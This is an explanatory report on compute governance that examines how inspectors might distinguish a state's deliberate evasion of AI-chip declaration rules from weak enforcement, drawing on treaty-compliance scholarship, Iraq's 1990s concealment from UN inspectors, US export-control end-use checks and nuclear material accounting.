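# Telling Deliberate Evasion from Weak Enforcement in Compute Governance

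## Inability, evasion and the evidence that separates them

Compute governance regulates artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it needs. For example, governments may count AI chips, restrict who can buy them, or require reports of the largest projects that run on them. When a state or company breaks one of these rules, the breach looks much the same to outsiders whether a government tried to enforce the rule and failed or never meant to keep it.

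Inspectors in a state that has agreed to list all its large AI installations might find an unlisted hall with 4,000 AI chips in an industrial park. Officials at the responsible ministry might apologize and blame poor records, and they may well be right. But officials concealing an order to leave the hall off the list would make the same apology, so the inspectors need another way to find out what happened.

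### What the rules count

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of the computation in running an AI model. Companies connect thousands of these chips into clusters in data centers. A training run is the computation that produces a model. For weeks or months, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the errors.

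The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers must report runs that exceed a threshold number of FLOP. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.) A declaration is a state's or firm's formal report of its chips, data centers or training runs.

The hall shows how chips and training runs connect. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and real work achieves about 40% of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the 4,000 chips perform

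4,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

An inspector who knows about the chips can therefore roughly estimate the maximum amount of training done there, while one who relies on the declaration will put that maximum at zero.

Regulators focus on chips because they are the part of AI that is hardest to copy. Anyone who has a trained model's file can duplicate it in minutes, and training methods spread through papers and the people who know them. Chips must be manufactured and shipped, only a handful of companies make the advanced ones, and a large cluster needs a building, cooling and several megawatts of power.

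The inspectors in the example are hypothetical. Today's binding rules on computing power, such as export controls on chips and reporting duties for developers, are mostly national or regional. The United States and China have agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in September 2026. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between the two countries that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Broader agreements include a Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, and an agreement on a global AI organization, whose signing China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported in July.

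None of these appears to give foreign inspectors a right to enter a data center. Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues still thought that finding arrangements both countries could accept would take more research, testing and talks with officials and industry (2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

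### Four explanations for the undeclared hall

A state may break the rule through incapacity, because it lacks the staff, records, law or skill to carry it out. For example, the ministry might have nine people for the whole country and a registry built from customs forms that do not distinguish AI chips from other electronics. In deliberate evasion, the state's leadership orders the omission or knowingly arranges it. In private evasion, the company that owns the hall deceives the government, for example by buying the chips through a reseller and lying to the ministry, and nobody in government knows or would approve. The awkward case is toleration, in which the government knows what the company did, could act, and chooses not to.

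Each explanation calls for a different response. A state that cannot keep a registry needs money, software, training and time. These will not help if the leadership wants the data hall hidden. Penalties make more sense in that case because they change what the leadership stands to gain. Private evasion calls for ordinary police work, with the state as an ally. A state that tolerates evasion already has the means to act but lacks a reason to, so pressure fits better than training.

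Mistaking inability for evasion does harm, and so does the reverse. A fine will not help a state with only nine inspectors hire more, and other poor states will notice and stay out of the agreement. Giving an evader advisers and a two-year grace period lets it carry on training runs for two more years and learn how inspectors work.

Treating a state as a single actor is also a simplification. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the United States settled its position for the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. The State Department drafted the position, and then the Commerce and Energy departments, the environmental agency, NASA, the budget office and several others had to clear it. Each agency wanted something different, and such disagreements continue after a treaty takes effect. Opponents inside the government usually continue the fight by arguing about what the text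 means.

Provincial governments can also defy the central government. In the mid-2010s, while the central government was pressing for cleaner air, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported industrial emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A foreign observer who saw only the false numbers might have concluded that China was lying about its air pollution, when the local governments were deceiving the national leadership too.

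It is therefore useful to ask who knew about the hall and how senior they were. The defense ministry could be running it without the knowledge of the commerce ministry, which files the declarations. If the leadership arranged it that way, the case is deliberate evasion, even though every official the inspectors meet will be telling the truth.

### How common is deliberate evasion?

In the 1990s, scholars of international law and international relations argued over how often states break agreements on purpose. The answer would affect how suspicious we should be of the hall before anyone has examined it.

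The American lawyers Chayes and Chayes adopted the working assumption that states rarely violate treaties willfully. They acknowledged that nobody can establish this by counting cases of compliance and violation. For example, there is no clear way to score Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They attributed most apparent violations to ambiguous treaty wording, a lack of capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take.

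Their account of capacity applies closely to computing power. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only states conduct such tests, and any state, however poor, can refrain from them. An agreement to cut sulfur dioxide is harder to keep. Governments sign it, but power plants and cars produce the gas, so each government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and build an agency that can enforce them. An agreement to declare AI chips resembles the sulfur dioxide case wherever private companies own the chips.

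States often fail to meet reporting duties even when they are probably acting in good faith. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met the duty to report their annual consumption of those chemicals. A group of experts convened by the treaty's members found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Rich states can have weak controls too. After the 1991 war, inspectors in Iraq discovered that its nuclear weapons program had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany. Chayes and Chayes remark that the will and the ability to control exports were presumably at their highest in those countries.

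The four explanations apply only if there was a breach, and if the agreement is ambiguous, there may not have been one. For example, it may be unclear whether the hall counts if the chips are still in their boxes or if a foreign cloud company owns them. In that case, the state may have read the agreement in good faith and left the hall out.

A state can also exploit unclear wording. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars along the periphery of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometers inside its border. It was debatable whether this counted as the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. Soviet officials maintained for years that it was a space-tracking station, but eventually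 conceded the violation and agreed to eliminate the radar.

Chayes and Chayes use Krasnoyarsk to illustrate how to separate willful violations from other failures to comply. The other parties ask for an explanation, examine it, address any genuine problem (with technical aid, say, or a clearer rule) and ask again. Repeating this resolves honest failures and eventually leaves a violator without excuses. The procedure is sensible and probably the fairest available, but at Krasnoyarsk it was slow. The hall in the example could complete several training runs in the time it took to exhaust the Soviet explanations.

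Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance is generally good but argue that this is not very reassuring. They imagine a school board member who has cut the music budget. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, counts about the same number of mistakes in each, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that her orchestras have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise tend to sign the treaties they expect to keep.

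A count of violations therefore leaves out the difficulty of the treaty. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two states would each set tariffs at 100% without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the agreement. A 5% cut holds if the victim of cheating retaliates for two periods, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

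They find the same thing in real agreements. Most of the reduction in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. SALT II, the US–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, by contrast, demanded a great deal from the major naval powers, and it had the worst compliance record in arms control. Some of the noncompliance came from ambiguity, because the treaty never defined "naval base" or "fortification". But the Japanese navy would have known that its cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20%.

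Fisheries are the most instructive of their cases for the hall. Compliance with the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions was poor for a long time. Monitoring catches is expensive, but many of the worst offenders were developed states that could have paid for it. They saw little point in disciplining their own fishermen while other countries' fishermen ignored the limits. In the terms used here, this was toleration, though on paper it would have been hard to tell from incapacity. A government decides how many inspectors it employs, so if the ministry has nine people, whoever set its budget may have been content with weak enforcement.

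The two camps cite the same success but explain it differently. Until 1978, the main rules against oil pollution from tankers limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check. New rules then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Chayes and Chayes emphasize that port authorities could easily verify the tanks and that compliance came close to 100%. Downs and colleagues emphasize that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. These explanations are compatible, since the rule worked because violations were both easy to see and expensive to commit.

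Downs and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about how much to suspect the state with the undeclared hall, though their argument has limits. The low rate of willful violation that Chayes and Chayes assume describes treaties in general, many of which demand little. An agreement that only required states to count chips might also demand little. But an agreement that kept a state from training models its leaders considered decisive would be among the deepest any state has signed, so the average for other treaties is weak evidence of how often states would willfully violate it. Downs and colleagues do not show that evasion is common in deep agreements, though. They offer a model and a set of cases chosen as counterexamples. Their argument is a reason to treat deliberate evasion as a serious possibility from the start, but deciding whether a particular state is evading requires evidence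 about its case.

### What makes a pattern count as evidence

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, describes how a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its simplest form uses odds. The prior odds are how probable deliberate evasion was, compared with incapacity, before the new observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Then:

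odds after the observation = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose incapacity starts out four times as likely as deliberate evasion, so the prior odds of evasion are 1:4, a probability of 20%. Inspectors ask to visit a second building, and the state refuses. If 60% of evaders and 20% of incapable states would refuse, the likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives odds of 3:4, so the probability of evasion is now 3/7, or about 43%. The refusal has more than doubled the probability of evasion, but incapacity is still more likely.

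The dispute between Chayes and Chayes and Downs and colleagues enters this calculation through the prior odds. Someone who thinks willful violation very rare might start at 1 to 20, and the same refusal brings that person to 13%. Someone who regards the agreement as deep and tempting to break might start at even odds and end up at 75%. They can agree completely about what a refusal is worth and still disagree about the state. (How high the probability has to go before a penalty is fair is a separate matter, one of standards of proof.)

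The probability that a refusal reflects deliberate evasion is lower once all four explanations are included. In another invented example, 40 of 100 undeclared halls are due to incapacity, 30 to private evasion, 20 to toleration and 10 to deliberate evasion. The refusal rates are 20% for both incapacity and private evasion, 40% for toleration and 60% for deliberate evasion. That gives 8, 6, 8 and 6 refusals respectively, or 28 in all. Deliberate evasion accounts for 6 of the 28, or 21%. Its odds against incapacity alone are still 3 to 4, as before. An analyst who forgets private evasion and toleration will report 43%, about twice the correct figure.

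Under this rule, if evaders and incapable states would produce a pattern equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds don't change, and the pattern doesn't help distinguish between the two. People find this hard to accept in practice when the pattern looks bad. Lost files, missed deadlines and officials who contradict each other may well come from an evader, but a ministry with nine people will produce them too. Such a pattern may still justify a second inspection.

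Here, a signature is a pattern that is more likely under deliberate evasion than under incapacity, so its likelihood ratio is above 1. People commonly propose four: obstruction of inspectors, reporting errors that keep favoring the violator, concealment more skilled than the rest of the state's work, and violations concentrated on the most valuable capabilities. But if a state has also lost track of thousands of obsolete chips, which nobody would bother to hide, incapacity becomes more likely.

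Estimating a likelihood ratio requires a baseline for how often, or how well, the same thing happens where no one has a motive to cheat. The Montreal Protocol provides a rough baseline for incomplete reports. About half of its members failed to report fully, and Downs and colleagues, who take the more suspicious view of noncompliance in this dispute, say that the protocol gave states little incentive to defect. If 50% of states with nothing to hide file incomplete reports, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100/50 = 2, even if every evader files one. Prior odds of 1 to 4 would then rise only to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. Poor states with nothing to hide file incomplete reports more often, so for them the ratio is closer to 1.

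Nearly every tanker owner installed the separate tanks, although they were expensive, so inability cannot have stopped many. A tanker without them was therefore much more suspicious than a government that failed to file a complete report. The undeclared hall lies somewhere between these cases. How suspicious it is depends on facts the inspectors can look up, such as how many halls the same ministry has missed when the owners had nothing to gain from hiding them, and how well the state keeps track of other expensive imports.

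## Obstruction of inspectors

Inspectors who find an undeclared data hall will want to see its purchase records, question its engineers and visit nearby buildings. Obstruction is anything the host state does, or fails to do, that keeps them from getting answers. A ministry with nine staff will obstruct inspectors without meaning to, so they need to compare its conduct with what a willing but badly run state would do.

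### The forms it takes

Outright refusal is the easiest form of obstruction to interpret, because a ministry that is only weak seldom has a reason to refuse. It may lack the legal power to enter private property, but it can explain that, apply for a warrant or ask the owner to open the door. Delay is harder to interpret, since understaffed offices are slow at everything. If a permit to inspect a fertilizer plant also takes five weeks, a five-week wait for a data hall is weak evidence of evasion. A willing ministry usually speeds up when the inspectors bring their own interpreter, car and draft permit.

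Inspectors sometimes get only partial access. They may find one floor locked, or be allowed to count the server racks but not to read the serial numbers. Incompetence also leaves gaps, but they are haphazard. If a door is locked because someone lost the key, for example, nobody objects when the inspectors return with a locksmith. When records are missing, the main clue is how the state treats substitutes. A state that never kept a chip registry can let inspectors reconstruct one from customs forms, electricity bills and sellers' invoices, while a state with something to hide has to block those too.

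Cameras, seals and meters left by inspectors can stop working. Where the power supply is bad, they fail as often at unimportant sites as at important ones, and a willing host reports the fault and lets a technician in. A camera that fails only at the data hall, in the week of a delivery, is more suspicious. Coached witnesses tend to give the same answer in the same words, whereas staff in a disorganized ministry contradict each other and admit what they don't know. Differences in testimony are probably the least reliable of these signs, because in a dictatorship a frightened engineer may wait for permission before giving even a harmless answer.

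It also matters whether the company or the government is obstructing the inspection. US export law separates the two in *License requirements that apply to entities*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). One clause covers a firm that refuses a check, gives false information or stalls until the check is useless. Another covers a host government that persistently fails to arrange one. If the data hall's owner locks out the ministry along with the inspectors, private evasion is the more likely explanation. Government toleration of the evasion becomes more likely if the ministry could send the police and doesn't.

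### What makes obstruction more telling

Obstruction is more suspicious when it begins after a specific question. Suppose the state has opened thirty sites over two years without trouble, and the refusals start the day after the inspectors ask about one electricity bill. A ministry does not normally lose its capacity overnight. (A coup or a budget cut might do it, so the inspectors should check for those.)

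Obstruction at only some sites is also informative, though it is easy to overrate. Suppose inspectors visit 40 sites, suspect four of holding undeclared chips, and fail to get into exactly those four. If the four failures occurred at random, all 91,390 possible sets of four sites would be equally likely, and only one would match the suspects. If an evader would certainly block those four, the likelihood ratio favoring evasion over random failure is about 91,000.

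But inspectors' failures to get in aren't random. The four suspect sites may all be on army land, where outsiders have trouble getting in regardless of what is inside. The right baseline is then other army sites where nobody suspects there are chips. If inspectors fail to enter half of those, four independent failures would happen one time in 16, and the likelihood ratio drops to 16. If a single commander decides access for all four sites, the ratio is only 2.

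The seniority of the person refusing access also helps show whether the refusal is deliberate. A guard without instructions will turn strangers away at any site, but a written order from the president's office almost rules out incapacity as the reason. Leaders who want deniability may therefore leave the refusal to a guard. Inspectors can respond by appealing to the guard's superiors and recording how long they take to overrule him.

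Perhaps the most useful test is whether obstruction continues after the inspectors have addressed the stated reason for it. If the ministry says it lacks staff and the inspectors offer staff, a continued refusal needs another explanation. If the ministry says the building contains secrets, the inspectors can offer managed access, an inspection arranged to let them verify a fact without seeing unrelated secrets.

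Whether obstruction is evidence of deliberate evasion depends on how likely innocent states are to obstruct inspectors. Counting how often obstruction accompanied past findings of nuclear noncompliance can't establish that likelihood, which governments badly misjudged in Iraq.

### Iraq hides its programs, 1991–1995

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had the job of verifying this, with the International Atomic Energy Agency handling the nuclear part. The resolution tied the lifting of economic sanctions to Iraq's cooperation.

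*Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025) reconstructs Iraq's decisions about what to hide, partly from Saddam Hussein's recordings of his own meetings, which US-led forces captured after invading in 2003. Iraq had been enriching uranium in secret, and after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 it started a crash program to build a bomb within six months. When the Gulf War ended, Saddam at first ordered enrichment to resume, but then told his officials to destroy the weapons secretly and cover up the programs that had made them. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to leave out everything except "the activities that are known already".

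Iraqi officials blocked UNSCOM from several sites. In September 1991 they tried to stop inspectors from leaving a facility with documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons work, which led to a standoff in the parking lot. At Rashdiya, where Iraq had developed centrifuges for enriching uranium, workers stripped the laboratory to its studs, removed the topsoil and built a replica without detectable traces of enriched uranium. When inspectors produced evidence of an activity, Iraq would admit to that activity and little else. US officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat".

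Anyone who inferred deliberate evasion from this behavior was right. The obstruction centered on particular sites and documents, and the policy came from the top. Iraq was hiding the history of its programs and, at first, probably the option of restarting them. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge research, at first thought the cover-ups were meant to preserve the program, but by 1993 he had concluded that they were mostly a reaction to foreign pressure.

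In August 1995, Kamil defected to Jordan. Within days he was telling UN inspectors and US intelligence about missile warheads filled with biological agents, the crash nuclear program and a procurement network in Europe. Iraqi officials listed the programs he knew about and disclosed them. To save face, they packed documents, microfiches and computer disks into boxes, put the boxes in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there.

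### The same behavior without the weapons

According to Pauly, the CIA later concluded that the chicken farm disclosures had been a genuine attempt to come clean and that major concealment operations ended in 1995. At the time, however, the disclosures strengthened Iraq's reputation as a skilled deceiver because they included weapons work that the UN had not suspected. UNSCOM opened a new investigation into how Iraq had concealed so much, and asked to visit more military facilities and Saddam's palaces.

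Iraq resisted, and in August 1998 it announced that it would stop cooperating. In November, under threat of attack, it promised to resume cooperation, but it reversed itself again, and UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December. The Security Council created a successor to UNSCOM in December 1999 (Ritter 2000, *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*), but Iraq did not readmit inspectors until late 2002. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles or active programs.

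According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), senior US officials treated Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might also be protecting his own security. A CIA review, published in the National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), conceded that analysts had concentrated on the hunt for weapons and thought too little about what a paranoid dictatorship would want to protect. The review found that by the end of 1995, most of what Iraq was saying was accurate.

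This mistake could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of regimes with hidden weapons would refuse to open a palace, and an analyst assumes that only 20% of regimes without them would. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which moves the probability of hidden weapons from 50% to 82%. If a disarmed dictator who fears a coup would in fact refuse 80% of the time, the ratio is 1.125 and the probability rises to only 53%.

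Iraq's cooperation also counted against it. According to passages Time quoted from the CIA review, clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency seemed to confirm that Iraq could and would conceal evidence. Some increase in suspicion was reasonable, because the new documents revealed past deception. But if an analyst would treat a refusal to disclose as evidence of hidden weapons, they should treat disclosure as evidence against them, at least until someone has read the documents. An analyst who would become more suspicious in either case has reached a conclusion before seeing the evidence.

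Coe and Vaynman note that US intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing prohibited weapons. Because Iraq was skilled at concealment, analysts did not expect to find direct evidence of continuing programs, so the lack of it was consistent with their conclusion.

### Why a disarmed Iraq kept inspectors out

The political scientist Koblentz, whose research Coe and Vaynman draw on, argues that Saddam was shielding the organizations that kept him alive. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Iraq's Special Security Organization was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam.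 In captured recordings, he and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Almost all the obstructed visits were to palaces or Special Security Organization facilities. This is strong evidence for Koblentz's explanation, but it also shows the limits of selectivity as a test. The obstruction was selective and deliberate, and it protected a real secret. But inspectors also had good reason to look for weapons at these sites, so they could not tell from the pattern which secret Saddam was protecting.

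Iraq's earlier deception may also explain its obstruction. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a leadership that saw no safe amount to reveal, because both further revelations and continued denial made it less likely that sanctions would end. In 1991, Iraq had also secretly destroyed most of its undeclared items, along with the records that could have proved the destruction. Missing records can therefore mean that a state cannot comply because of an earlier deception.

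The leadership also had trouble controlling its subordinates, who feared that new disclosures, even authorized ones, would anger Saddam. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), a seminar talk based on Iraqi and UN sources, admitting past deception in the last months before the war would have strengthened the case for an invasion, and the regime had much more difficulty getting subordinates to cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realized. In this report's terms, the difficulty with subordinates was a form of incapacity, though it occurred in a state with a long record of deliberate evasion.

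Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his account, Iraq's leaders doubted that compliance would ever end the sanctions. In early 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official US policy. Saddam told advisers that the choice was between "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

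Coe and Vaynman offer a more general explanation. They argue that any inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a dangerous military advantage. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. In simplified form, and leaving out the discount for time, their condition for deterring cheating is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × R ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the probability that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the probability that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. R is what the state loses if its cheating is discovered, G is what it gains if an attempt succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

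For example, let λ = 0.1, R = 10, G = 50 and k = 1. The expected gain is 4 and the expected loss is 1 + 9τ, so monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts. If the weapon is worth 80 instead of 50, monitoring has to catch at least two-thirds. Now suppose that catching more than half would require searching the leader's homes, which would reveal to his enemies how to kill him. A deal is then possible only in the first case. In the second, the leader will refuse adequate inspections even if he does not intend to arm.

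The other cases suggest that states with no violation to hide refuse inspections fairly often. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had become. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its military resisted inspections more to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Refusal is therefore not a reliable sign of competence, since a state may refuse access to hide its weakness.

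The three explanations are compatible, but they fit different events. Protecting Saddam best explains the closed palaces of 1996–1998, but not why officials fought over nuclear documents in a parking lot in 1991. Fear of admitting past deception explains the false declarations before 1995 and much of the incomplete disclosure in 2002 and 2003. Coe and Vaynman explain why no inspection arrangement satisfied both sides, but they overstate the case in claiming that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse without the trade-off. Pauly's recordings show that officials also feared punishment for what they would have to admit.

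A more familiar explanation is that Saddam was bluffing because he wanted Iran and his domestic enemies to believe he still had the weapons. Pauly finds no new evidence for this in the captured records. Still, the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Saddam had wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild his weapons while appearing to cooperate. It was reasonable to suspect that he would rearm if he could, but closing his palaces to inspectors was weak evidence that he already had.

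### Honest refusals at data centers

A data center, like a palace, can hold other secrets next to the things inspectors want to see. A trained model's weights (its internal numbers) may be worth billions of dollars and fit in a file that a visitor could steal. Customers' data passes through the same machines, and the operator may have a legal duty to protect it. Some data centers do military work, and a government may treat even the amount of that work as secret.

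Almost any operator, whether or not it was evading the rules, would refuse to let an inspector log in to its machines, so the likelihood ratio of that refusal is close to 1. Counting the chips requires much less access. Inspectors learn the most from a refusal when they have asked for the least revealing access that would answer their question.

The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the United States later proposed access to a single missile factory. It also devised a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

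An offer for the building across from the hall could follow the same principle. The inspectors would first ask the state to give its reason for refusing in writing, then design the visit around it. If the state is worried about model weights, the inspectors would enter without electronic devices, the operator would switch off every screen, and the inspectors would count chips and read serial numbers. If it is worried about customer data, the operator would also cover any labels that identify customers. If the work is military, inspectors from a third country could attach a meter to the incoming power line that shows only whether the building draws more than one megawatt. At about one kilowatt each, 4,000 AI chips draw about four megawatts before cooling. The state could also propose another method, as long as it lets inspectors answer the same question.

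The offer needs a short deadline, and someone should watch the gates until it expires. Four thousand chips fit in about 500 servers, which trucks could remove in days. With more time, a state could also rebuild the room, as Iran did at some sites before inspectors arrived.

In the previous section's invented example, the odds of evasion against incapacity were 3 to 4 after the state refused the ordinary visit. Suppose that, among states that refuse the ordinary visit, 85% of the honest ones and 25% of the evaders would then accept the managed visit. A second refusal has a likelihood ratio of 75/15 = 5, which raises the probability of evasion from 43% to 79%. Acceptance has a ratio of 25/85, which lowers the probability to 18% before the inspectors count any chips.

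The offer of managed access works less well when the fact in question is itself a legitimate secret, such as the existence of a large cluster at a military site. It also works less well when the host has reason to think the inspectors are spies, as Iraq did. Managed access cannot help a state that expects punishment whatever it shows. In February 1998 Iraq agreed to let inspectors into eight presidential sites accompanied by senior diplomats. The visits took place, but Iraq stopped cooperating six months after the agreement. An offer should therefore specify what the state will gain from a clean result.

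### The US policy on prevented end-use checks

The US Commerce Department has a policy that avoids the question of motive. An end-use check is a visit to confirm that an exported item is where its buyer said it would be and is being used as the buyer declared. AI chips are subject to these checks, including one in 2025 at the data-center company Megaspeed. American officials need the host government's help for many of these checks abroad, and some governments don't provide it.

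On October 7, 2022, BIS set deadlines for checks that host governments hold up. If a government's lack of cooperation prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the stricter Entity List. A company could therefore go from no restrictions to the Entity List in little more than four months.

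Companies on the Unverified List cannot receive goods under exceptions to the licensing rules, and their suppliers face extra paperwork. Suppliers to a company on the Entity List need a license for the items its entry specifies, which can be everything US export rules cover. A committee of several departments adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

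In the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), BIS justified the policy by the risk of diversion. Without timely checks, it cannot tell whether a company is passing controlled goods to someone else, so the company poses a significant risk even if its government is at fault. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) reported that Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's top enforcement official, gave the same reason. The policy is hard on a company that would willingly accept a check, but it gives the company a reason to lobby its government, and BIS does not have to prove what anyone intended.

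The same rule added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List and removed nine after BIS had verified them. Akin Gump notes that seven of the nine had been listed only since February, and takes this as a sign that cooperation can get a company off the list quickly. The removals also suggest that Chinese authorities could arrange checks when they chose to. BIS did not disclose why it added each of the 31. It lists companies when authorities block a check, but also when it cannot find them at their stated address or they cannot produce the goods, so the additions alone do not show that Chinese authorities blocked checks.

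The best-known of the 31 was Yangtze Memory Technologies, a maker of memory chips. BIS moved it to the Entity List on December 16, ten days after the second deadline would have expired. The Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) attributes the move to a risk that the company would divert goods to listed firms such as Huawei, not to a prevented check. BIS has also penalized companies for their own obstruction. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 26 Entities* describes a batch of listings whose grounds included "dilatory and evasive conduct during end-use checks".

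The clause on host governments was still in the regulation in December 2024, and the memorandum with the deadlines appears in BIS's *Enforcement Policy Memos*. But BIS has recently made little use of the Entity List. According to Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. The Commerce Department paused export control actions affecting China after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025.

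Koren and Spicher describe a pause in listings, not a repeal of the 2022 policy. Still, a pause makes a refusal weaker evidence of evasion. When obstruction can cut a country's companies off from their American suppliers, a government with nothing to hide has a strong reason to allow the check, so a refusal is more suspicious. If the consequences are minor, a government may refuse simply because it dislikes having American officials inspect its companies.

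## Reporting errors that favor the violator

A state can open every building to inspectors and still mislead them by reporting false numbers. If the numbers are wrong, the inspectors have to work out why. A common idea is that honest mistakes should include both overcounts and undercounts. A careless clerk will list some chips twice and miss others, so the errors partly cancel out. If nearly every error makes the state's holdings look smaller than they are, the errors may be deliberate.

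Errors that favor the violator point to deliberate evasion only if honest errors are about as likely to go one way as the other, and often they aren't. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem since the 1970s, because they regularly find that a plant has less plutonium than its records imply.

### Balancing the books at a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock. At the end of each period, the operator measures what is there and calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

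MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A positive MUF means that the operator found less material than the records imply, and a negative MUF means that the operator found more.

How close MUF should be to zero depends on the material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary says it should be zero where a plant handles countable items, such as sealed fuel rods. Any other result points to a problem, though it may be only a bookkeeping mistake. With powders and liquids, the operator has to measure weight, volume and concentration, and each measurement has some error. The IAEA expects a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of about 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% at a separate waste store.

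For example, if a reprocessing plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium between two stocktakes, its material unaccounted for (MUF) has a standard deviation of about 10 kg. An alarm usually requires a MUF of two to three standard deviations (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015, *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*). At this plant, the alarm would require 20 to 30 kg, while the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon.

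AI chips are countable items. Suppose a state starts the year with 10,000 of them, imports 6,000, exports or scraps 1,000 and counts 14,200 at the end. Its MUF is 800 chips, and no measurement error can excuse that. (Inspectors can draw up a similar compute balance for the operations that the chips perform, where measurement error does matter.)

The 4,000 chips in the undeclared hall might not affect this calculation. If the ministry never recorded their arrival, they are missing from both the receipts and the closing stock, so the books balance. *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) describes a similar choice for a nuclear plant operator who wants to divert material. The operator can report honest figures and hope that measurement error hides the loss, or falsify the figures so that the books balance and hope that inspectors don't notice.

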